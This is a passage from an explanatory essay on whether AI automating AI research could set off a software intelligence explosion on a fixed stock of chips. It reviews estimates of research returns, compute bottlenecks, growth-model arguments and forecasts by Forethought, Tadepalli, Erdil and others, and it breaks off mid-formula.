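Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also come from years when the stock of chips was growing, which may account for some of the progress. After allowing for gains in ability as well as efficiency, Forethought estimates r at 1 to 4 under past conditions, but lowers this to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

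In its later paper, Forethought adjusts Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, to reach its own best guess. It doubles the figure to 2.8, because a developer can use more efficient training to make systems more capable. It raises the result to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training, and lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. It then cuts the figure to 1.7, since researchers in the past could pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 for the easy gains that will have gone by 2030. The result is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That is only 0.2 above the tipping point, and each of the five adjustments moves r by at least 0.5, so a modest disagreement about any of them could turn acceleration into a slowdown.

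### How much room software has to improve

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. A pocket calculator, for example, will never match a leading scientist, however good its software. Individual improvements have limits too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that makes chips do useful work half the time. Better code could at most double that.

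Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI has taken over AI research, or between a million and ten million billion times. The estimate combines the gains needed to match the efficiency of human learning with the gains possible beyond that. A person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28, human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

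The other part is how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. People don't live long enough to take in as much experience as their brains could use, and they spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Brains also have to fit inside skulls, and signals move through them slowly. Forethought assigns a factor to each of seven such handicaps and multiplies them, which gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. It then lowers the top figure to 10 because some of the handicaps may overlap. Most of the factors are guesses. For comparison, the largest historical gain Forethought found was about a hundredfold over three years, in the efficiency of training a system equivalent to the language model GPT-2. Forethought also mentions that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

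In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so a starting value of 1.2 drops to 1 a sixth of the way there, measured in orders of magnitude. Even with a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range, progress stops accelerating once software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

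### How much progress might fit into a year

When AI first takes over all the research, progress would jump to a higher speed even before better software starts to speed up further research. Forethought considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. But the company has no more chips than before, and the 30 systems duplicate some of each other's work, so the model has software progress speeding up only about 15 times. The extra thinking speed contributes a factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5, and the extra copies contribute a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8.

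Five AI researchers who were asked about the same scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies that software progress would become ten times as fast. Forethought settles on a range of 2 to 32 times as fast for software progress, with a median of 8.

It then runs many simulations with different values for the initial jump, r, the distance to the limit and the amount of duplicated work. In about 60 per cent of them, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years do. Forethought regards these as rough estimates and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

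The size of the initial jump explains most of this result. By the same conversion, a sixfold jump in software progress is enough to fit three years of progress into one, even if the pace never changes again. Under Forethought's assumptions, there is a 60 per cent chance of a jump at least that large, and a 17 per cent chance of one at least twentyfold, which is enough for ten years in one. The full simulations give similar figures, 57 and 18 per cent, because the loop speeds progress up in some runs, progress slows down in others, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The 60 per cent figure therefore depends much more on the speed of fully automated research than on whether r is above 1.

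### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Forethought's model assumes that the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and experimental compute is exactly 1, so more labour always helps, but by less and less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, derives the condition for explosive growth at other values of σ when the stock of chips is fixed.

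| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, or r > 1 | Labour can replace compute, so research effort grows in step with software. |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × labour's share > β | Labour still helps, but the fixed stock of compute holds it back. |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | Compute caps research effort, so ideas would have to get easier to find. |

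Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. So the simple condition r > 1 applies only if researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu tested whether AI companies can easily replace researchers with compute by looking at how the companies responded to prices. A restaurant that can easily replace waiters with ordering screens will buy many more screens when wages rise. Similarly, if AI companies can easily replace researchers, they should use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. A 1 per cent rise in relative wages should raise compute per employee by σ per cent. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

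Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. But this estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. As companies train larger models, a realistic experiment may also have to be larger. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

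Weak data may explain part of the conflict. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute a company used for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The higher estimate of σ isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of such checks as similar, but the two values are on opposite sides of 1, the crucial value in their model.

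Tom Davidson, a co-author of both Forethought papers, has defended the possibility of an explosion against this objection. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large workforce of AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting a run, and stop each run once the result was clear. And as software improves, an experiment of a given size takes fewer chips.

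The last point helps only if experiments can stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest models by the same factor, so a company that always tests its ideas at the largest scale can't run more tests than before. Forethought replies that the number of large experiments a company can run has not really grown in the past either, because extra compute has gone into larger models, yet software has improved quickly.

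Davidson has also argued that a bottleneck may allow a large speed-up before it slows progress. Economists often express substitution with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. If ρ is −0.2 (σ of about 0.83) and labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^5 = 32. For the translator in the earlier example, whose σ was 0.5, the maximum is 2. With ρ at −0.2, a 900-fold increase in labour would raise research effort about tenfold. Progress would eventually slow, because effort could not keep rising while ideas got harder to find. Before then, a bottleneck this mild could still allow years of progress in months.

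Training new systems also takes time. In Forethought's example, a developer whose software becomes 30 times as efficient could use a factor of 10 to make the next system larger and the remaining factor of 3 to train it faster. If training times keep shrinking fast enough, training delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. In a later paper, Forethought added retraining to its model and got much the same estimate of how many years of progress would fit into one year.

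### Research tasks that only people can do

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. Tadepalli's model, which requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, leaves a shrinking share of the tasks to people. If people do a share h of the tasks and the rest is practically free, research effort can reach at most

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the people could achieve by themselves and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. With his central value of 0.61 for σ, research effort can reach about 6 times L when people still do half the tasks, and about 370 times L when they do a tenth.

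For an explosion, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply, which is the r condition, and the limit set by the human tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings per doubling of research effort the efficiency returns in the first case and the capability returns in the second, and both must be above 1.

To calculate the efficiency returns, he measures how fast AI systems are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. He combines four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling prices of publicly available models. The result is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, so software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from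 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating the capability returns requires a measure of how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He uses how long skilled people took on METR's tasks to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. He concludes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still done by people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

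The estimate of 3.45 is well above 1, but it depends on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, AI takes over the remaining work more slowly, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall to a similar figure if one research task cannot replace another at all, and to only about 0.5 with both changes. METR also says its tasks are tidier than real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so the time horizon may overstate how much research AI can take over.

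Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them, and only the capability returns were in another 37 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it is a share of simulations across ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. If AI progress fails to accelerate, the more likely reason in his model is that AI labour isn't getting cheaper fast enough.

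His sources also disagree most about efficiency progress. Three of the four estimates lie between 0.92 and 1.17, and the fourth is 0.09. The low estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that would have helped models of any size. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued on a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

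Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work at its existing scale, as university laboratories already do.

Tadepalli's model does not include experimental compute as a separate input, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion that the two conditions allow. It also leaves out full automation and treats AI that is better than any human researcher at a task only as a gain in efficiency on that task. An AI with far better judgement about which ideas to pursue might speed up research more than the model assumes.

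### How strong the loop is before full automation

The loop can in principle accelerate progress while people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how close it has come. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

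(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software growth) > 1

They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. For the last quantity, they use the past relationship between compute and index scores, which gives 6.5 index points for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale. An additional point therefore takes about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, more software efficiency and, with a return of 1, about 15 per cent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if every additional point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

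The actual gain is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If their productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

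But the threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. The same rough figure of 9 per cent would then be above the threshold. A faster rise in research effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues did not include this growth because they did not know how much of total research spending it represented.

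The gain per point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the gain from the next point.

An experiment by METR gives a reason to expect a weaker loop. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents made the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had used a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They seem to have run out of easy gains. The result comes from a single run on one task, so we can't infer much from it about what the next generation of systems can achieve.

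### Experiments that could settle the main disagreements

Ho and Whitfill, who produced two of the estimates of r, argue that existing data are too weak to settle the debate and that researchers need to run experiments. For example, the result depends on what counts as research effort. If effort includes compute for experiments as well as staff, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that it has grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year. Using this rate instead of Tadepalli's 0.86 lowers his efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. This change in definition alone would make the simple loop slow down instead of speeding up.

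More years of the same data might not help much, because staff numbers, compute and the size of the largest models have risen together, and it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their results. If teams with many researchers and little compute kept making good progress, a compute bottleneck would look less likely.

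Such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could use AI labour instead. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they could work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish figures they already have, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent on running AI for research.

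According to Tadepalli, the most valuable quantity to measure would be the rate at which the most advanced AI systems become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In his simulations, an explosion never occurs when this rate is in the slowest fifth of its range, and occurs 85 per cent of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other quantities together.

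## The argument that the loop implies absurd growth of the whole economy

Nobody knows whether AI research could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. If it could, AI systems that got better at research would probably also get better at other paid work, some of which adds to the economy's output. As software improved faster and faster, output should also grow faster and faster, until the world economy was growing by hundreds or thousands of per cent a year. Some people treat this as a forecast, while others could find it so absurd that they conclude the loop must fail somewhere.

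### Three claims that conflict

Pass-through is the elasticity of output with respect to AI software, or the percentage by which output rises when software improves by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. As long as the economy's other inputs don't shrink,

growth rate of output ≥ pass-through × growth rate of AI software

It follows that these three claims cannot all be true:

- The growth rate of AI software rises without limit.
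- Pass-through never falls below some fixed positive number, its floor.
- The growth rate of output never exceeds some ceiling.

Any two of them can be true together, but not all three. Suppose that pass-through never falls below 0.1 and output never grows by more than 30 per cent a year. Over large changes an elasticity works as an exponent, so software that becomes 14 times as efficient raises output by a factor of at least 14^0.1, or 1.3. A more than 14-fold improvement in one year would therefore push growth above the ceiling. The table gives the yearly software improvement that would push growth above other ceilings.

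| Pass-through | Output grows by 10% | Output grows by 30% | Output grows by 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.1 | 2.6-fold | 14-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 0.01 | 14,000-fold | 250 billion-fold | 10^30-fold |

A low pass-through only postpones the conflict, because a growth rate that rises without limit eventually exceeds every number in the table. This applies to a software explosion as Tadepalli defines it, and also to Ord's A log A growth, which never reaches infinity. If software reaches infinity on some date, output does too by that date.

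Pass-through can always be positive and still have no floor above zero. Suppose software improves 10-fold in one year, 100-fold in the next and 10,000-fold in the year after, while pass-through falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to 0.01. Output grows by about 10 per cent each year. Without a floor, software progress can therefore accelerate without limit while the economy grows at a steady rate.

If software efficiency has a limit, as Forethought's model assumes, its growth rate can't rise forever and the three claims no longer conflict. Whether the explosion still implies absurd economic growth then depends on the value of pass-through. With a pass-through of 0.01, even Forethought's most generous limit, a 10^16-fold improvement, would raise output by only 45 per cent, or less than 4 per cent a year if it takes a decade. The same improvement would raise output 40-fold with a pass-through of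 0.1, and about 4 billion-fold with 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much a given improvement in AI raises GDP.

### A thousandfold gain in one year

A software explosion can have extreme effects on output even if it lasts only a year. Three years of AI progress at Forethought's pace would raise effective compute a thousandfold. Suppose this progress happens within one year, that the added compute provides a thousand times as much AI labour, and that AI already does nearly all the economy's work.

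Economists call a production function with constant exponents, like the bakery formula, Cobb-Douglas. In such an economy the exponent on labour is also the share of income that pays for labour. If that share is 0.6, output rises by a factor of

1,000^0.6 = 63

At 3 per cent growth, an economy would take 140 years to expand that much. The calculation holds the number of machines and buildings fixed. If that number also rose a thousandfold, output would rise a thousandfold as well.

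The assumption that AI already does nearly all the work matters a lot. Suppose instead that people do most of the work at first and keep working as AI labour increases a thousandfold, and that an hour of AI labour can replace an hour of human labour.

| AI's share of all labour at the start | Total labour rises by a factor of | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 1,000 | 63 |
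| 10% | 101 | 16 |
| 1% | 11 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.06 |

The same thousandfold gain could raise output by 6 per cent or by 6,200 per cent. In this example, pass-through equals 0.6 times AI's share of labour, so it starts close to zero and rises as AI does more of the labour. In the bottom row, a second thousandfold gain would raise output another 15-fold. Someone who saw only the first gain might wrongly conclude that software hardly affects the economy.

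### Why growth models predict explosive growth

Economists also reached the idea of explosive growth without assuming a software explosion. They took standard growth models and asked what would happen if machines could do people's work.

Davidson explains the result with a feedback loop from history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Growth in the richest economies then settled at a steady rate. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, more output can again lead to more workers, because a richer economy can build more chips and robots even if people don't have more children.

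Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for growth to accelerate in a model of this kind. If output rises by 1 per cent and people invest a constant share of it, the economy eventually has 1 per cent more capital. It also does more research, which improves technology by about 0.32 per cent, a figure Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom and colleagues.

Without AI that can replace workers, 1 per cent more capital raises output by only about 0.3 per cent. Adding the 0.32 per cent from better technology gives 0.62. Each 1 per cent of extra output therefore leads to only another 0.62 per cent, and the effect dies away unless the population grows. When machines can also serve as workers, doubling the machines doubles output, so the exponent on capital rises from 0.3 to 1. The total is then 1.32. Each 1 per cent of extra output now leads to more than 1 per cent of further output, and growth is hyperbolic.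 The condition is

exponent on capital + 0.32 > 1

Growth would still accelerate if the exponent were as low as 0.68. The 0.32 here corresponds to r in the software loop, and it is far below 1, so better technology could not sustain the acceleration without investment in machines.

Growth could pass 30 per cent a year even if technology stopped improving. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, the economy uses its savings to build AI workers and ordinary machines. They combine the price of AI chips with a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, and find that the hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and each AI was as productive as an average American worker, the economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year as long as it saved at least a fifth of its income. Western countries have saved that much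 in the past. Growth would be explosive, but its rate would be bounded because it settles at a constant level.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In the simplest, machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. If each machine can build half a machine a year and owners put all the new machines to work, the stock of machines grows by 50 per cent a year without any new inventions. If technology also improves, each machine can build more machines each year than it could the year before, so the growth rate keeps rising. In the standard models of saving they consider, people don't reduce their saving fast enough to prevent this.

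Growth can speed up even if machines don't replace workers everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines by themselves, but making consumer goods still takes both workers and machines. If the exponent on machines in producing consumer goods is 0.3, a 50 per cent rise in the number of machines raises consumption by 13 per cent. They regard this as a special case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in consumer goods to be exactly 1. If it were below 1, the shortage of workers would limit consumption.

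A resource in fixed supply can keep an economy's growth rate bounded. If land, meaning all natural resources, earns a constant 5 per cent of income and technology improves at a steady rate, a fully automated economy grows at 20 times that rate, compared with 1.5 times in an economy where people do the work and capital earns a third of income. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year would therefore speed up to about 27 per cent after full automation and stay there. Trammell and Korinek call this limit a technicality when land's share is so small, but it still caps the growth rate. The cap disappears if technology improves at an ever faster rate.

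They also consider a resource that the economy can't replace, which would eventually stop growth. They think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

Other models leave more room for bounded growth. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of their work, automated research could raise the growth rate or even lead to a singularity. But if some tasks remain essential and hard to speed up, machines could do nearly everything while the economy still grew at a limited rate.

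### Automating research without automating production

A software explosion automates AI research, whereas most of these models automate production. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to transform growth in almost all the models they review. Whether automating research alone is enough, they find, depends on how much research can proceed in parallel and whether other limits on research remain.

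Suppose AI supplied a thousand times as much research effort in every field, while people went on doing all the production. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32, technology would in time improve by a factor of about 1,000^0.32, or 9. This would be an enormous change, but it might take many years, because researchers would have to work through the ideas and many experiments, such as crop trials that depend on a harvest, can't run any faster.

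Davidson has since returned to the question with three economists. Their presentation, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), begins with the claim that automated AI research would be "enough to kick off intense feedback loops" and lead quickly to the automation of everything else. Their later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this claim. It models several research sectors that help one another, and lets higher output fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

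This doesn't contradict Trammell and Korinek, who studied research automation in isolation. In the simulation, other sectors also become slightly automated and the economy reinvests what it gains. The result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if AI improved rapidly at research and hardly at all at other work.

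### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument from a software explosion to explosive growth rests on several assumptions, each of which could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The software loop accelerates, and for long enough to matter. | r could be below 1, experiments could run short of compute, or software could approach its limits early. |
| The abilities that speed up AI research are also useful in the rest of the economy. | AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at nursing, building or management. |
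| Pass-through has a positive floor. | The work that AI can't do could hold output back more and more as the rest becomes cheap. |
| Developers use a steady share of their chips for ordinary work. | A developer could keep nearly all its chips for research. |
| The economy's other inputs don't shrink. | People could work much less, or a war could destroy factories and power stations. |
| Businesses put better AI to use without long delays. | Regulation, old equipment or caution could hold them up for years. |
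| Official statistics record the gains. | Some benefits could reach people as free services that GDP largely misses. |

The 63-fold example also depends on the assumptions that a thousand times the effective compute provides a thousand times as much useful labour and that AI labour can fully replace human labour.

How a developer used its chips would matter most early on. If it always used half for research and rented out the rest, AI labour for research and AI labour for rent would grow at the same rate. But during a software explosion, a developer would have good reason to put off renting out its chips, because a day of research now might let the same chips do twice as much paid work next month. The wider economy could get little of the gain until the developer decided that further research was no longer worth the wait.

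### A forecast or a reason for doubt

Someone who accepts both the accelerating loop and the floor on pass-through should expect growth without limit. Someone confident that growth will stay bounded can instead conclude that either the loop stops accelerating or pass-through has no floor. If they're also confident that pass-through would stay high, they should doubt that the loop keeps accelerating.

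This sceptical argument has no standard statement in the literature, so it has to be reconstructed. The closest published arguments have different targets. Davidson discusses the objection that some models have implausible implications, such as infinite output in finite time, but he treats it as an objection to explosive economic growth, not to a software explosion. Thorstad rejects a rapid intelligence explosion, but because its defenders haven't given enough support for their assumptions about growth. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that software could take off without more compute and data, yet he finds explosive economic growth quite plausible.

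Against a literal infinity, the sceptic is on firm ground, since a finite planet can't produce infinite output. But Forethought and Ord already accept that real growth would level off. A sceptic who wants to rule out a thousandfold gain in software has to argue that the resulting economic growth is too improbable, and how far that argument goes depends on probabilities. The chance of a software explosion can be no higher than

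chance of explosive growth ÷ chance that a software explosion would cause explosive growth

If you think explosive growth this century has a 1 per cent chance, and that a software explosion would have a 90 per cent chance of causing it, you should give a software explosion in that period at most a 1.1 per cent chance. If you think a software explosion would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing explosive growth, the limit rises to 10 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Starting from their figure, the limit is about 56 per cent, even if a software explosion would have a 90 per cent chance of causing explosive growth.

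Many economists would probably start by assuming that explosive growth is unlikely. In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. Davidson estimates that their answers imply a chance of explosive growth well below 1 per cent. However, the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average, and the survey gave them growth figures for the twentieth century but no information about the long acceleration before it or the possible effects of advanced AI. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30 per cent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

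The steady growth of the past 150 years is also weaker evidence against a software explosion than it looks. People did nearly all the research during that time, and the growth models above also predict steady growth when people do the research. The record would count heavily against an explosion only if we had some reason to think growth would stay steady after AI took over the research.

### Explosive growth without a software explosion

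Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to make the economy grow explosively, but they don't expect a software explosion to be the cause. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talking about an intelligence explosion is "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Engines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time, and he thinks those changes were perhaps just as important. He expects very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

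Erdil's essay gives three reasons to doubt a software explosion. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because real workplaces are full of details that a focus on writing code leaves out. If he is right, by the time AI can take over AI research, it will be able to take over many other jobs too, or soon will be. He also argues that research would run short of experimental compute and data, and that many important software improvements seem to work only at large scale.

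He admits that these reasons are "not very strong", and that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed. He gives a specific version a probability of roughly 10 per cent: algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months during the next ten years, while the stock of compute no more than doubles. This estimate is for a large, temporary speed-up, so a singularity or a growth rate that rises forever would presumably be less likely still.

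Erdil describes a different order of events, in which AI first takes over a large part of the economy's work. The economy then grows faster and reinvests its output in chip factories, power stations and other capital, which provides the compute and data for further AI progress. He calls this a broader economic singularity. It can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it gives no reason to expect that automation to arrive sooner.

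He expects this to take a long time. In April 2025 his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30 per cent chance of it happening within ten. One reason is that he assumes AI workers will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. By his estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years' time.

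The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI labour needs as much computing power as a brain. If better software let AI do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, it would need only a hundredth of the chips. A software explosion could produce such a gain, so Erdil's hardware estimate isn't independent evidence against one. The estimate supports his timeline only if his other reasons for doubting a software explosion hold up.

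Erdil and Besiroglu accept two steps in the absurd-growth argument. They think AI that can replace workers would raise output enormously, and they don't treat explosive growth as impossible. They disagree that software could do this while the stock of chips stays the same. They therefore don't rely on the sceptical argument, which assumes that such growth is absurd.

The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who builds AI systems, questions Erdil's apparent assumption that factories, power stations and other physical capital can grow only so fast. Such capital has grown quickly before. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 per cent a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by about 14 per cent a year between 2004 and 2007. Skilled labour also accounts for much of the cost of equipment. An MRI scanner often costs more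 than $1 million, largely because specialists design and make its complex parts in small numbers. If AI made this labour very cheap, the engineer argues, the capital stock might grow faster than it ever has.

A reply to the post points out that people would still want to decide what to produce and check the results. It cites a claim that AI writes 30 per cent of Google's code, although the company's programming has become only 10 per cent faster.

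The engineer also estimates how fast solar power could grow. A solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it, so an economy that relied entirely on solar power could at most double its electricity supply each year. If each unit of output still needed as much electricity as before, output could grow by at most 100 per cent a year. This is well above the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth, but far below the 63-fold rise in the earlier example. To grow 63-fold in a year with twice the electricity, the economy would have to use about one thirtieth as much electricity per unit of output. Such a limit easily allows the growth that Erdil and Besiroglu expect, but makes it hard to believe that a thousandfold gain in software would pass through to output within a single year.

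## Whether the loop needs a growing economy to pay for it

Better AI may require economic growth as well as cause it, because chips, data centres and power stations cost money and a larger economy can buy more of them. A software intelligence explosion avoids this requirement by definition, because the stock of chips stays fixed. The developer still has to pay for electricity and staff, but if those bills don't grow, its income doesn't have to grow either. A shortage of money could stop the explosion only if better software were of little use without more chips.

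### Software that works best with more chips

Some past software progress depended on having more chips. According to an earlier estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, swapped its newer features for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same standard. Most features changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including a switch to a new type of network, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 in small training runs.

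The new type of network was the transformer, which underlies today's chatbots. It replaced the LSTM, a common choice for language models before 2017, and its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the factor is about 77. By contrast, upgrading a 2017 transformer to a modern one saved about the same proportion of compute at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested.

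Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the balance between model size and training data. An influential recipe from 2020 put too much of any extra compute into larger models rather than more data. A better recipe, published in 2022, gives much the same results in small runs but saves more and more compute as runs get larger. They caution that they don't know which recipe the developers of many models followed.

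They can account for a 3,360-fold gain in total. (An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930, the total that Tadepalli uses.) The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

These results also mean that measured software progress depends on the baseline model. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, steadily widening the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer, a researcher who compared new models with an LSTM would have recorded steady software progress, while one who compared them with the first transformer would have recorded none. With a fixed stock of chips, the transformer's lead would stop widening.

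However, the experiments cover a narrow range. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while leading models have many thousands of times as many. Most of the 3,360-fold gain is therefore extrapolated. The figure also covers only the main phase of training, and developers have since made large gains in later phases.

Cunningham and colleagues show what would happen if all software progress depended on scale. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, where T is training compute, so better software can always make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme case:

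capability = min(A, T) × T

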